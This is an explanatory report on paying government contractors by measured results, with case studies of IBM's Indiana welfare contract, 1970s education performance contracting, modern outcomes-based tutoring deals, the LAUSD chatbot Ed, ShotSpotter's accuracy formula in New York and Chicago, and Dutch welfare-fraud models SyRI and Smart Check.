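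In *International Business Machines Corporation v. State of Indiana* (June 2019), the Indiana Supreme Court upheld Welch's award but shortened the period for which IBM could claim interest. Justice Geoffrey Slaughter dissented on the main award. He argued that IBM should not have to pay for the more expensive hybrid system that the state chose later, because it had agreed to build a remote one. The state had asked IBM to take on the hybrid as a change to the contract, which suggested that the original terms did not cover it. In his view, those costs fell under a separate $3 million limit. He warned that vendors might respond by charging more or refusing to work for the state.

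His objection shows a weakness in using the award to measure the harm IBM caused. The damages reflected the price of a replacement system that the state had redesigned, while much of the harm had fallen on people who lost food, cash or medical benefits.

In October 2019 the court resolved the last point in dispute by changing the starting date for the interest to 14 March 2018 (*Int'l Bus. Machines Corp. v. State*, 2019, published by the Indiana Office of Court Services). The two sides had sued each other on 13 May 2010, so the litigation lasted nine years and five months, more than three times as long as the contract. The $78.2 million went to the state. The welfare applicants' class action had sought changes to the agency's practices, not money.

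## Paying education vendors by test results

Indiana measured IBM mostly on process, such as how quickly staff answered calls. Some US school districts have instead paid companies according to how much pupils learn, using test scores as a proxy. Districts first tried this around 1970, and a milder version has spread since the Covid-19 pandemic.

### Texarkana

In autumn 1969 the school system in Texarkana, Arkansas, hired a company called Dorsett for a project meant to reduce dropouts. Dorsett's teaching machines, which contained no AI, presented lessons in small steps and asked questions along the way. The contract paid Dorsett by each pupil's gain in grade levels, with one grade representing about a year's normal progress. According to GAO's *Evaluation Of The Office Of Economic Opportunity’s Performance Contracting Experiment* (1973), the company guaranteed a gain of one grade, and its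 pay depended on how far pupils' gains exceeded that.

The first reports, in early 1970, were good. Then Dorsett's teaching material turned out to contain questions from the test, a practice GAO describes as "teaching to the tests". Pupils can answer a question they have already practised without having become better readers, so nobody could tell how much of the gain was real.

Hall and Stucker's *Performance Contracting in Education* (1971) reported that nearly 100 districts had used such contracts for reading and mathematics. Early reports of success led the Office of Economic Opportunity (OEO), the federal anti-poverty agency, to plan a large experiment. Its director, Donald Rumsfeld, was especially enthusiastic, according to the Association for Talent Development's *Washington Report* (1970).

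Teachers' unions were hostile to the contracts. A January 1971 column (Albert Shanker Institute, 1971) compared them to quackery, arguing that no honest lawyer guarantees a client success. It also argued that the firms were overselling teaching technology that was not ready for wide use. The unions had jobs to protect, but the experiment soon gave some support to both complaints.

### The federal experiment

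The Office of Economic Opportunity's experiment ran for the 1970–71 school year and cost about $6 million. It covered six firms, 18 school districts and about 27,000 pupils, including those in the control groups. Each firm taught reading and mathematics in three districts to low-income children who were well behind in both subjects.

Up to three-quarters of a firm's pay depended on standardised tests at the start and end of the year. The rest depended on five shorter tests along the way, each with a pass mark of 75 percent. Every firm guaranteed a minimum gain, which ranged from half a grade to a grade and a half, and on the main tests it earned nothing for a pupil who fell short. One firm guaranteed 1.5 grades for its older pupils. For each pupil who reached that level in a subject, it earned:

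payment = $82.50 + $15 for every tenth of a grade above 1.5

The firm therefore earned $285 for a pupil who gained 2.0 grade levels in reading and 1.8 in mathematics, and nothing for a gain of 1.4.

With a threshold like this, small test errors can change the payment a lot. Suppose two pupils each really gain 1.4 grades, but the test shows gains of 1.1 and 1.7. The firm collects $112.50 for the second pupil, although neither reached the guarantee. But if both pupils really gain 1.6 grades and the test shows 1.3 and 1.9, the firm collects $142.50 instead of $195. The threshold also gives the firm a reason to concentrate on pupils close to it and neglect those unlikely to reach it.

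OEO compared the firms' pupils with control groups at other schools in the same districts. In the grades with comparable scores, the firms' pupils gained between 0.3 and 0.9 of a grade on average, and the control pupils between 0.2 and 1.0. The largest difference, in eighth-grade mathematics, was 0.2 of a grade in favour of the control group. OEO concluded in June 1972 that the firms had not done significantly better than ordinary schools.

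GAO thought the experiment too flawed to support any conclusion about performance contracting. OEO had planned to assign schools at random but instead gave the firms the weakest schools in each district. In 56 percent of the comparisons GAO examined, the control pupils started the year with higher scores. Pupils who start ahead tend to progress faster, so this put the firms at a disadvantage. Some control classes also had more than twice as much teaching time. A contractor checked that the firms were not teaching the test questions, a precaution that Texarkana had shown to be necessary, but nobody checked the control schools.

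These faults are serious, but they probably did not hide a large success. Garfinkel and Gramlich (1973), in *A Statistical Analysis of the OEO Experiment in Educational Performance Contracting*, reanalysed the data with methods designed for poorly matched groups and errors in the first test, and found that the firms could not produce the large improvement they had promised. A small improvement could still have gone unnoticed.

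The payments did not work as planned either. On the main tests, the firms earned an average of 33 percent of the maximum. OEO then gave them about $845,000 for lost teaching time. In one district and part of another, it also dropped the incentive terms and paid the firms' costs instead. It argued that conditions beyond the firms' control had made teaching harder. GAO replied that many of these adjustments went beyond the contracts. It found that the final payments to the three firms that had settled by March 1973 bore little, if any, relationship to pupils' achievement.

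OEO designed the experiment to last one school year, and the results did not justify another. In its report, OEO called the outcome "clearly another failure" in the search for ways to help poor children. The agency was also losing its funding, as the president's budget for fiscal 1974 gave it no direct appropriation.

Norfolk, Virginia, had the opposite problem from Texarkana, where the lessons had matched the test too closely. *Case Studies in Educational Performance Contracting* (Carpenter, 1971) reports that Norfolk's teachers emphasised vocabulary and word recognition while the tests emphasised comprehension, and that the scores were disappointing. The low scores may have been a poor measure of what pupils had learned from the lessons they were given. Norfolk still planned to extend the programme to all its remedial reading classes, partly because it cost about 25 percent less than similar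 programmes.

### Outcomes-based contracts today

Districts now call the approach outcomes-based contracting, and they use it mainly for tutoring and educational software. A district pays the vendor part of the price for delivering the service, and the rest depends on whether pupils use it and meet agreed academic goals. Some contracts also reward vendors for exceeding the goals (Blad, 2023, *Districts Try New Approach to Contracts*).

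Suppose a district buys tutoring for 500 pupils at up to $1,000 each. It guarantees the vendor $600 per pupil and pays the other $400 only if the pupil reaches the goal. If 300 pupils reach it, the vendor receives $300,000 plus $120,000, for a total of $420,000, or 84 percent of the maximum. Under the OEO contracts, a vendor with the same success rate could have earned much less, because its whole fee depended on tests.

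There is no national test for these contracts, so the district and the vendor choose the measure, which can be the state's yearly test or a shorter one that the district gives several times a year. The district also has duties, above all to make sure that pupils attend. If it fails to meet them, it may have to pay even if the pupils miss their goals. This protects the vendor from problems it cannot control, which OEO had to deal with after they arose. Even so, Education Week's *Districts are jumping into “outcomes-based” contracting. But is it showing results?* (2026) reports that one vendor told researchers "we do feel like we have an outsized share of the risk", because it had to pay the setup costs while events in the district could reduce its pay. For instance, if a teacher trained on the software leaves, the replacement may need time to learn it.

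The nonprofit Center for Outcomes Based Contracting (2026) is the main promoter of these contracts, and its 2025 impact report covers 46 of them, worth $28 million. Pupils achieved more than 21,000 outcomes under these contracts, and vendors earned 70 percent of the money that depended on results. That percentage may include payments that districts owed after failing in their own duties, so it does not measure how many pupils succeeded.

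The first independent evaluation appeared in August 2026. Krausen, Tanner and colleagues (2026), at the research organisation WestEd, studied eight districts that had adopted the contracts early. They wanted to measure the effects of ten tutoring and software programmes by comparing pupils who had scored just below the cutoff for getting help with pupils who had scored just above it. These groups should be nearly identical, so a later difference between them probably comes from the programme. FutureEd's *What Happens When Tutoring and EdTech Vendors’ Pay Depends on Student Results?* explains that the comparison worked for only four of the ten programmes. In some of the others, schools had filled empty places with stronger pupils, or eligible pupils had not turned up.

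Three of the four programmes raised achievement. The fourth, an online tutoring service, ran for about two months instead of most of the school year. At least one contract covered an AI product, a reading tutor. Second-grade pupils who used it were substantially more likely than similar pupils who did not to reach proficiency on the state reading test, but older primary pupils did not benefit.

This is better evidence than OEO had, though it comes from a few programmes and applies most directly to pupils near the cutoffs. It also doesn't show whether the payment terms made any difference, since a good reading tutor might work just as well under an ordinary contract. Testing that would require comparing the same product under both kinds of contract, which neither WestEd nor OEO did. Each of the eight districts also received about $80,000 worth of coaching from the Center, which had commissioned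 the study. Schools and vendors met regularly to review data and focused more on attendance, but the coaching alone could have caused both changes.

Districts spent about as much on these contracts as they would have on traditional ones, though WestEd did not formally analyse cost-effectiveness. Some vendors reported losses. According to the evaluation, as quoted by K-12 Dive, districts may be getting more intensive services for a similar price.

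Some governments are adopting outcomes-based contracts before stronger evidence is available. A new Michigan law requires schools to use one to get money from a $50 million fund for online or virtual tutoring. The Center is testing cheaper support, at less than $10,000 per district. If results hold up with less coaching, there will be stronger evidence that the payment terms themselves help.

### Los Angeles and the chatbot "Ed"

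By contrast, the Los Angeles Unified School District bought its AI product by asking vendors in February 2023 to propose a "fully-integrated portal system" that would give pupils, families and staff a single place to find information and online tools. In the request, quoted in *LAUSD and AllHere* (Fittes, 2024), the district said the portal should promote "student acceleration, growth and achievement". It was mainly supposed to address absenteeism. The district also asked for chatbot features, a single login and its own branding and colours.

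Three companies bid, and the district chose AllHere, a small Boston company with little experience in AI. It was best known for an automated system that texted families about matters such as absences. The contract was worth about $6 million over five years. The district would own the product, and the two sides planned to share the profits from selling it to other school systems.

Superintendent Alberto Carvalho launched the chatbot, Ed, in March 2024. He said it would be available immediately to 55,000 pupils in 101 schools. According to *Los Angeles Unified and AllHere Partner to Launch AI-Driven Learning Acceleration Platform* (Lucariello, 2024), the platform's features included progress reports on grades and attendance, and alerts about steps that pupils and families could take.

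In June, AllHere furloughed most of its staff, and the district, which had paid about $3 million, soon switched Ed off. Officials say the district received specific products and services for that money and suffered no financial harm. Keierleber and Moore (2026), in *AllHere Set Meeting With LAUSD Leaders Months Before Landing $6.2M Chatbot Deal*, found this hard to substantiate because the district had been slow to release invoices and other records. The reported size of the trial had also shrunk from 55,000 pupils to a sample of pupils and parents at a few schools. AllHere never delivered some of the other services in the contract, according to Government Technology's *FBI Raids LAUSD Superintendent's Home in AI-Related Probe*.

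Even if the officials are right about the invoices, the district has no evidence that Ed reduced absence or helped anyone learn. Officials defend the payments by pointing to what AllHere delivered, but a finished portal doesn't necessarily improve attendance. Linnette Attai, a data-privacy consultant quoted by Fittes, said that a plan for jointly building an AI tool should set milestones and specify how to measure effectiveness. She said it should also allow the project to be stopped, because developers sometimes discover that an idea won't work.

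The contract's payment terms probably weren't the main reason Ed failed, since AllHere was running out of money. The company filed for bankruptcy in September 2024. Two months later, federal prosecutors charged its founder, Joanna Smith-Griffin, with securities fraud, wire fraud and aggravated identity theft. They allege that she inflated the company's revenue and customer base and used a fake email address she had created to send false financial information to investors, according to EdWeek Market Brief (2024). She pleaded not guilty. By September 2025, the court had postponed conferences in her case three times so the two sides could discuss a possible resolution. The case file showed no further activity as of March 2026.

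A separate FBI investigation became public on 25 February 2026, when agents searched Carvalho's home and office. They also searched the Florida home of Debra Kerr, a consultant and longtime associate of his. Kerr had helped AllHere win the contract and says the company owes her $630,000. Carvalho says he had no role in choosing AllHere and denies wrongdoing. He resigned in June (CBS News, *LAUSD Superintendent Alberto Carvalho resigns amid FBI investigation*). As of that month, prosecutors had not charged him with any crime (Education Week, 2026).

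The district has made public little from its own inquiries. In July 2024 Carvalho promised a task force to examine the contract and expected it to finish in about three months. Keierleber and Moore found that the task force had published nothing by March 2026. The district's inspector general also opened an investigation after a former AllHere manager said the company had failed to protect pupils' data, but the office's reports for 2024 and 2025 do not mention AllHere.

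### Choosing what to pay for

Under an outcomes-based contract, AllHere would probably have run out of money sooner, because it would have had to pay its staff before any test results arrived. But the district would have had to decide at the start which pupils should use Ed and what should change for them. That would have given it a reason to count users, and it would have noticed early if there were hardly any.

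Paying for results creates the problem Texarkana had, where a vendor can gain by drilling pupils on the test questions or by choosing pupils who were likely to do well anyway. Subjects outside the test may also suffer, as the multitask model in economics predicts when pay depends on only part of a job. Paying for deliverables removes the incentive to manipulate scores, but it also removes the vendor's financial reason to care whether pupils learn, unless the vendor hopes for a contract renewal.

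Splitting the fee reduces both risks without removing either. A larger guaranteed share reduces what a vendor gains by cheating, but also what it gains by succeeding. A test that the vendor has not seen and does not administer protects better against gaming, but it can be expensive. OEO expected to spend $614,000 on testing pupils and analysing the results, but the estimate rose to almost $1.1 million, about a third of what it expected to pay the firms for teaching. A district can save money by using a test it already gives, though a familiar test is easier to teach to.

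## Gunshot-detection contracts and the 90 percent accuracy target

Cities that buy gunshot detection often judge the vendor by a rate calculated partly from the vendor's own alerts. The best-known product is ShotSpotter, made by the California company SoundThinking (called ShotSpotter, Inc. until 2023). More than 170 police departments used it by mid-2024. New York and Chicago both wrote a 90 percent target into their contracts, and auditors in both cities found that most alerts led to no confirmed shooting.

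### From a bang to an alert

ShotSpotter uses a network of outdoor microphones, more than 2,000 of them in New York. At least three sensors must pick up a loud bang for the system to locate it. According to SoundThinking, software works out the source from small differences in when the sound reached each sensor, and an algorithm classifies the sound. An employee at the company's review centre then listens to the recording, looks at the shape of the sound wave, and confirms or changes the classification, usually within a minute.

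Reviewers dismiss most sounds. If they decide a sound was gunfire, the police receive an alert with the location, the number of shots, and any sign of several shooters or automatic weapons. In Chicago, officers were told to respond as they would to a gun crime in progress. Fireworks are hard to filter out because they sound like gunfire, so how reviewers handle uncertain cases matters a lot.

### Which mistakes count

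New York's police department, the NYPD, has used ShotSpotter since 2014 and added a performance standard when it renewed the contract in 2021. New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department’s Oversight* quotes the guarantee, under which 90 percent of gunfire "will be detected and located within 25 meters of the actual gunshot location". It applies only to outdoor gunfire inside the coverage area, from weapons without a silencer and with standard ammunition above .25 calibre. The monthly rate is:

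performance rate = alerts ÷ (alerts + missed incidents + false negatives)

A missed incident is a confirmed shooting that the system did not detect. A false negative is a shooting that the sensors picked up but the software or the reviewer dismissed. The company supplies the number of alerts, and the police have to report both kinds of error, which they can do only if they learn of the shooting from a 911 call or a patrol. The formula has no separate term for a shooting placed more than 25 metres from where it happened, so a misplaced alert presumably lowers the rate only if the police report it as a miss.

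An alert set off by a firework counts as a success because it adds one to both the numerator and the denominator of the accuracy rate.

If the rate in a borough is below 90 percent in at least two months of a quarter, the city gets a credit worth two weeks of that borough's fees. In a letter responding to the audit, SoundThinking (2024) puts the maximum at $1,128,418 a year, which is about 15 percent of the annual fees it lists. Between April 2022 and June 2024 it paid $90,756, or roughly half a percent of the fees for that period. In July 2022 four of the five boroughs were below 90 percent, but the city got a credit only for Manhattan that quarter, because no other borough was below 90 percent in a second month.

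New York's terms are still stricter than most. Other cities usually measure the rate across their whole coverage area, which can hide a low rate in one area, like the 78 percent that Manhattan's rate fell to in February 2022.

### A month with 1,000 alerts

Suppose ShotSpotter sends 1,000 alerts in a month, and officers find evidence of a shooting at 130 of the locations. The police also learn of 100 shootings that the system missed or dismissed. The performance rate is 1,000 ÷ 1,100, or 90.9 percent, so the company meets its 90 percent target even though officers found no evidence of a shooting for 87 percent of its alerts.

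The next table shows what happens if the reviewers become less careful or more careful about false alarms, while the number of real shootings they catch stays the same:

| | Original month | 500 more false alarms | 500 fewer false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 1,000 | 1,500 | 500 |
| Confirmed shootings among them | 130 | 130 | 130 |
| Shootings missed or dismissed | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Share of alerts confirmed | 13% | 8.7% | 26% |
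| Contract performance rate | 90.9% | 93.8% | 83.3% |
| Meets the 90% target? | Yes | Yes | No |

The careful reviewers save the police 500 wasted trips but miss the 90 percent target. In general, the company passes as long as the errors reported against it are no more than one-ninth of its alerts, so every nine false alarms allow it one more missed shooting. The company benefits from this one-sided error counting whether or not anyone there sets out to exploit it. The performance standard gives SoundThinking no reason to limit false alarms, though it has a commercial reason to do so, since officers who keep finding nothing may stop trusting the alerts.

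ShotSpotter reported 130 of the 230 confirmed shootings in the original month, or 57 percent. That figure is too low if some of the 870 unconfirmed alerts were real gunfire. If all of them were, the detection rate for shootings known to the police would be 90.9 percent.

But the police don't know about every miss. SoundThinking cites a police estimate that 75 to 80 percent of shots-fired incidents in New York never reach 911. If missed shootings go unreported at that rate, the 100 known misses represent 400 to 500 actual misses. The detection rate would then be 67 to 71 percent, even if every alert was genuine.

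### What the auditors counted

Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department’s Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) and the New York audit of June 2024 both compared alerts with what officers found:

| | Chicago | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Period | January 2020 to May 2021 | July and September 2022, January to June 2023 |
| Alerts | 50,176 | 8,317 |
| Test | Police recorded a probable gun crime | Police had evidence such as shell casings, video, a victim, a witness or a 911 call |
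| Alerts that passed | 4,556 (9.1%) | 1,055 (12.7%) |

Excluding the 8,346 Chicago alerts with no recorded outcome raises the share to 10.9 percent. In New York, officers confirmed between 8 and 20 percent of alerts each month. In June 2023, they responded to 940 alerts and confirmed 122. The auditors estimated that officers spent about 427 hours at the other locations, or twice that if two officers responded to each alert.

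The monthly figures in the New York City Comptroller's audit may also indicate over-reporting. The two sampled months of 2022 averaged about 890 alerts, of which 19 percent were confirmed. In the first half of 2023, the monthly average was about 1,090 and the confirmed share was 11 percent, while the contract rate reached at least 90 percent in every borough. Under the contract's formula, issuing more alerts can raise the score even if a smaller share is confirmed. This evidence is weak, because two months are a small sample and the auditors had picked July 2022 for its low contract rate. The company had also moved and replaced sensors in Harlem, which could have reduced the misses without over-reporting.

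False alarms can also affect people who live near the sensors. The Chicago inspector general linked 1,056 alerts to at least one police stop, and officers recovered a gun after 152 of them. In some other stop reports, officers cited the area's many alerts rather than a particular one. The inspector general concluded that the technology had changed how some officers saw and treated people in those areas.

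Chicago's system also seems to have fallen short on the errors its contract did count. Reporters from South Side Weekly and Type Investigations (2024) checked whether police-confirmed outdoor shootings had a ShotSpotter alert within half a mile and an hour, a far looser test than 25 metres. The detection rate never reached 90 percent. They also obtained an internal police analysis that put the rate at about 80 percent over 20 months, although the department had publicly claimed 95 percent accuracy. According to The Appeal's *In Chicago, ShotSpotter Failed to Detect Hundreds of Shootings*, police emailed the company 575 times in 2023 to report gunfire the sensors had missed. In one December 2022 shooting, the system missed 55 rounds that wounded two men. In emails, the company blamed broken sensors, and executives said they could not admit this to the city.

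### Is an unconfirmed alert a false alarm?

SoundThinking's chief executive, Ralph Clark, answered the New York audit by arguing that "the absence of evidence of a shooting isn't evidence of absence". He pointed out that revolvers don't eject casings and that people who fire from a car may take the casings with them. Witnesses often refuse to talk, and officers who arrive at night can't access private security cameras. He attached five recordings that he said were plainly gunfire, though police had confirmed none of them.

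An unconfirmed alert may be genuine. In June 2023 officers ruled out a shooting for only 5 percent of alerts and left another 82 percent unresolved, so the share of false alarms could be anywhere from about 5 to 87 percent. Comptroller Brad Lander later overstated his own audit's result when he said that alerts sent police to car backfires and other loud noises nearly 87 percent of the time.

However, a lack of evidence doesn't show that a shot was fired either, and the contract counts all unresolved alerts as successes. SoundThinking also cites an independent review that found accuracy above 97 percent across its customers. The reliability of that figure depends on how the reviewers identified false alarms, which the letter doesn't describe. Cities could measure accuracy better by firing test shots and setting off fireworks at known times and places, without telling the reviewers. They could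 also have independent analysts listen to a random sample of alerts.

Even a perfectly accurate sensor might produce many alerts that lead police to little evidence. The share of alerts that are confirmed is therefore a poor measure of the technology's accuracy, but it is a reasonable measure of how often police find evidence when they respond, which is part of what the city is paying for.

### Response times, arrests and gun violence

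The NYPD's main argument is that faster alerts save lives. The comptroller's auditors found that in June 2023 officers reached ShotSpotter locations in 3 minutes 50 seconds on average, compared with 5 minutes 28 seconds for 911 calls about outdoor shots. Public data had suggested a gap of about five minutes, but they compared ShotSpotter alerts with all critical 911 calls, including burglaries.

The NYPD objected that the auditors timed responses from when the 911 call came in, although people may wait before they phone. The auditors also left out the 43 seconds that ShotSpotter took on average to send an alert. The real advantage is therefore larger than 1 minute 38 seconds if callers typically wait longer than 43 seconds and smaller if they wait less, but nobody has measured how long they wait. In Chicago, South Side Weekly found that police had acknowledged, in a footnote to a report comparing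 the two response times, that the report's data were inaccurate.

Studies of crime disagree. The Chicago inspector general summarises the research on St. Louis and on 68 counties, and SoundThinking's letter cites the rest:

| Place | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| St. Louis | Quasi-experiment (no random assignment) | 911 calls about gunfire down about 30%, police responses up 80%, no significant fall in crime |
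| 68 large metropolitan counties | Trends from 1999 to 2016 | No significant effect on gun homicides or on arrests for murder and weapons offences |
| St. Louis County | Police beats with and without sensors | Police learned of four times as many gunshot incidents; reported assaults down about 30% |
| Winston-Salem | Before and after, with comparison areas | Aggravated assaults down 26% near the sensors and up elsewhere |
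| Cincinnati | Before and after, with control areas | Reports of shots fired down about 45% |

The county study is the broadest, but it could have missed a local effect because sensors often cover only a few square miles of a county. The smaller studies can detect such an effect, though SoundThinking chose which ones to cite. Cities also tend to install sensors where gunfire has been unusually bad, and violence there may fall afterwards even without them. If the reports in Cincinnati's result came from residents, the result is also less reliable, because residents may stop phoning when they expect the sensors to report gunfire. In St. Louis, calls fell without a significant fall in crime.

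Crime rates also don't measure whether gunshot detection helps responders reach victims sooner, which may save lives without preventing crimes. Pittsburgh reported that over two years ShotSpotter was the only source that alerted first responders to 13 shooting victims. New York's performance rate doesn't measure this benefit either.

### What the cities did next

The New York auditors recommended that the NYPD evaluate ShotSpotter properly before renewing the contract, and develop standards that account for unconfirmed alerts. They also wanted it to publish the share of alerts confirmed, the number of shootings missed, the staff time spent on unconfirmed alerts, and response times compared with 911. The NYPD refused to delay the renewal and did not commit to developing the standards or publishing the figures. It complained, fairly, that the auditors had not proposed a formula. Paying the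 company solely by the share of its alerts confirmed would create the opposite problem, because the company could raise that share by suppressing doubtful alerts. A sound standard would need to limit both false alerts and missed shootings.

The department signed a renewal running until December 2027, but the comptroller's office declined to register it in February 2025. New York City Comptroller's *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* (2025) explains that the company had tried to add an option for a further year, which city rules did not allow, and that the police had signed without the required legal approval for the changed terms. The audit was not a reason for the refusal, since the office can reject a contract only on procedural grounds. Lander said at the time that the contract still gave the company no incentive to reduce false alarms. It is unclear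 whether the formula has changed since.

Chicago had extended its $33 million contract in December 2020, eight months before the inspector general's report. Mayor Brandon Johnson, who had campaigned on cancelling the contract, announced in 2024 that he would not renew it. Hours before it was due to expire that February, the city agreed to keep the service until 22 September, followed by a two-month transition (FOX 32 Chicago). The City of Chicago's *Modification Summary Report* gives 22 November 2024 as the final date.

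Two years later the city still had no replacement. In June 2026 the mayor's office supported finding one, but the mayor's allies on the council questioned whether Chicago needed the technology at all (ABC7 Chicago, *Chicago's search for ShotSpotter replacement stalls amid delays from Procurement Department*, 2026). On 18 November the council gave the chief procurement officer 30 days to award a contract or explain the delay (Lum, *Chicago City Council sets 30-day deadline for ShotSpotter replacement*, 2026). Phoenix has renewed its own $6 million contract, despite what Buchanan describes as limited data showing that the technology is effective (*Phoenix renews $6M contract for controversial gunshot detection tech*, 2026).

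## Dutch welfare-fraud detection: a national law and a city pilot

New York and Chicago gave ShotSpotter a published performance target, although the target did not cover false alarms. The Dutch government published no target for SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie, or "risk indication system"), which linked personal records to look for welfare and tax fraud. A court stopped SyRI in 2020, largely because nobody outside the government could check how it worked. In 2023, Amsterdam piloted a welfare model that outsiders could examine in detail, but abandoned it too.

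### A purpose as wide as the welfare state

Dutch agencies linked files for years before a law specifically covered SyRI. In the Waterproof project, which began in 2005, they compared the water consumption of people on social assistance in 65 municipalities with their declared living situation. After the data protection authority criticised the project, investigators built a closed system, known as the "black box", to link records and develop risk profiles.

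Parliament gave the practice a firmer legal basis from January 2014 through Article 65 of the SUWI Act, which governs how work and benefits agencies are organised. A decree later that year set out the details. The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) describes both. Two or more public bodies could form an alliance and ask the Minister of Social Affairs and Employment to run SyRI for them. The eligible bodies were municipalities, the tax administration, the immigration service, the labour inspectorate and the two agencies that pay national benefits.

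Under Article 64, the alliances' purpose was to prevent and combat the unlawful use of public money in social security and income-dependent schemes, tax and social security fraud, and breaches of labour law. That covers both a cleaner who fails to declare a few hours' work and an employer who runs an illegal workshop. The Raad van State, the council that advises on Dutch bills, had warned while the bill was in preparation that both the purpose and the system were broad.

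The decree listed 17 categories of data that SyRI could use, including work, taxes, fines, property, housing, education, pensions, debts, benefits, permits, health insurance status, and whether a person had to take a civic integration course for immigrants. The government defended the length of the list in its official gazette, the Staatscourant (2014), arguing that excluding data in advance was undesirable because projects could have different themes. The court later found it "hard to imagine any type of personal data" that would not qualify.

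Each project had to name a concrete aim, the participating bodies, the data and the risk model. But each body decided whether its own data were necessary, and no independent party reviewed the combined file before the minister approved the project.

### How SyRI produced a risk report

A foundation that handles data exchange for municipalities collected the files and replaced names, addresses and citizen numbers with codes. Its software then compared the coded files with a risk model. The decree (Staatsblad, 2014) defines a risk model as a set of predetermined indicators that point to a higher risk of the listed abuses.

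Each indicator was worth points, and rarer indicators were generally worth more. A total above a preset threshold produced a "potential hit". The government gave only a few examples of indicators, such as a bank balance that had grown exponentially in a year, or several garages and many newly registered vehicles in one person's name. But a rare event is not necessarily suspicious, since an inheritance can also sharply increase a bank balance, so the points needed to be validated against the results of real investigations. The State told the court that the labour inspectorate had done this, but did not provide the information the court needed to check.

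The foundation decoded the potential hits and sent them to analysts at the inspectorate, who decided which ones deserved investigation. For those, the minister issued a risk report, a finding that a named person or company had an increased risk of fraud or another listed abuse. A risk report could not by itself justify cutting a benefit, but it could stay in a register for two years, and the police and prosecutors could ask for it. People could ask to see their own entry, but the government had no duty to tell them it existed.

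A review clause required agencies to report the outcome of each risk report within 20 months of a project's start, and required the minister to use those results to evaluate the risk model. As the court described them, the rules did not set a minimum share of SyRI's risk reports that had to be correct, or require the minister to publish the actual share. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether a project had succeeded.

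Between 2008 and 2014, 22 of 160 joint anti-fraud projects used SyRI or its precursors. Five more followed after the new rules took effect, including two in Rotterdam and one each in Haarlem and Capelle aan den IJssel. The State confirmed that it had used SyRI only in what it called problem districts. The claimants in the court case argued that the projects "have not borne fruit". The judgment gives no figures for the frauds found or money recovered in the five projects, so it neither confirms nor refutes their claim.

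### What the court could not check

The claimants were a coalition that included human rights lawyers and privacy groups, and the trade union federation FNV joined them. They relied mainly on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. A government may interfere with private life only if the law provides for it and the interference is necessary in a democratic society for one of several listed aims, such as the country's economic wellbeing.

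The Hague District Court sided with the State on the aim, accepting that fighting fraud protects public support for social security. It cited undisputed estimates of €153 million in social security fraud and between €500 million and €1 billion in welfare fraud. It also held that the purpose clause, taken alone, was specific enough. The court rejected the argument about fruitless projects because European case law did not require the State to establish beforehand that SyRI would be effective.

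Proportionality was harder to judge, because the court had to weigh SyRI's benefit against its intrusiveness and could not tell how intrusive it was. The State described a simple decision tree that compared facts already on file, while the claimants feared data mining and self-learning software. The court assumed that the government was not using such methods at the time, but found that the legislation allowed them. It could not verify the State's description, because the State had disclosed neither the model nor the indicators.

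The State said it kept the indicators secret because people who knew them could change their behaviour to avoid them. That is a real risk with any published measure, as Goodhart's law suggests, but it justifies withholding the indicators only from the public, not from every independent reviewer. The court left room for such a compromise, since it objected to secrecy without compensating safeguards.

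The court found few such safeguards. Because SyRI ran only in poorer areas and used so much data, it might have linked fraud to low income or an immigrant background, and the court could not tell whether the inspectorate had prevented this. The steering group that advised the minister on each project was made up of agencies with their own interest in catching fraud, and its advice was not binding. The State had done one privacy assessment for the legislation as a whole, before the EU's current data protection rules applied, and none for individual projects.

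On 5 February 2020 the court declared that Article 65 and the SyRI chapter of the decree had no binding effect. It didn't find that SyRI had discriminated against anyone. It also didn't identify a faulty calculation, as Australian lawyers could with Robodebt, because it never saw SyRI's. Privacy First, one of the claimants, reports that Rotterdam and several other municipalities had already stopped using SyRI in 2019, and that the government did not appeal.

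The court left Article 64 in force, so agencies could still exchange data to fight fraud, but not through SyRI. The closest thing to a replacement is the Data Processing by Partnerships Act, a later law with a different scope. It took effect on 1 March 2025 and covers four existing partnerships that work on matters such as organised crime, money laundering and complex care cases, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Entry into effect of the Data Processing by Partnerships Act* (2024). Its preamble, in the Staatsblad's *Wet gegevensverwerking door samenwerkingsverbanden* (2024), refers to any objective of weighty public interest, which is hardly narrower than SyRI's purpose clause.

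One difference is that people receive a notice when the partnerships exchange their data, according to the Dutch technology publication Computable. FNV still opposed the law, as did the National Client Council, which represents people on benefits and had also taken part in the SyRI case. Both feared a repeat of the childcare benefits affair, in which the tax authorities wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud. The data protection authority objected to several drafts.

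### Amsterdam's Smart Check

The childcare affair also influenced Amsterdam. Nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children, had been falsely accused, and the national government resigned over it in 2021. Amsterdam's welfare department had begun designing its own model, Smart Check, in 2019, and wanted to show that a city could do this fairly. The city gave journalists the code and documents they asked for. The resulting investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw appears in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

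Smart Check had no statute of its own. The city described the system's purpose in the national Algorithm Register, in an entry titled *Researchworthiness* in the machine-translated English version. The city wanted to stop people receiving benefits they would later have to repay, to spare others a needless investigation, and to keep social assistance affordable. Investigators can demand bank records and visit homes unannounced, and more than half of their investigations of applicants found nothing wrong. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases. It predicted savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 fewer people facing debt collection.

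The model was an explainable boosting machine, a form of machine learning that calculates how much each input should raise or lower a score and adds up the effects, so staff can see what drove the result. It used 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality, age and postcodes, which can indirectly reveal ethnic background. An application that scored above 0.56 went to the enforcement department, where one employee checked whether it needed investigating and another investigated. A third employee, in the income department, made the final decision.

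The target variable was whether an application was "investigation-worthy". The model learned this from about 3,400 past investigations, so it could also learn the investigators' prejudices. The city admitted that the labels were open to interpretation. More than half of the past cases carried the label, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 percent of people.

### Choosing what fairness means

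To test the first version, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts then re-examined the applications it had flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual cases with the journalists, so it ran their tests on its own records and gave them the totals.

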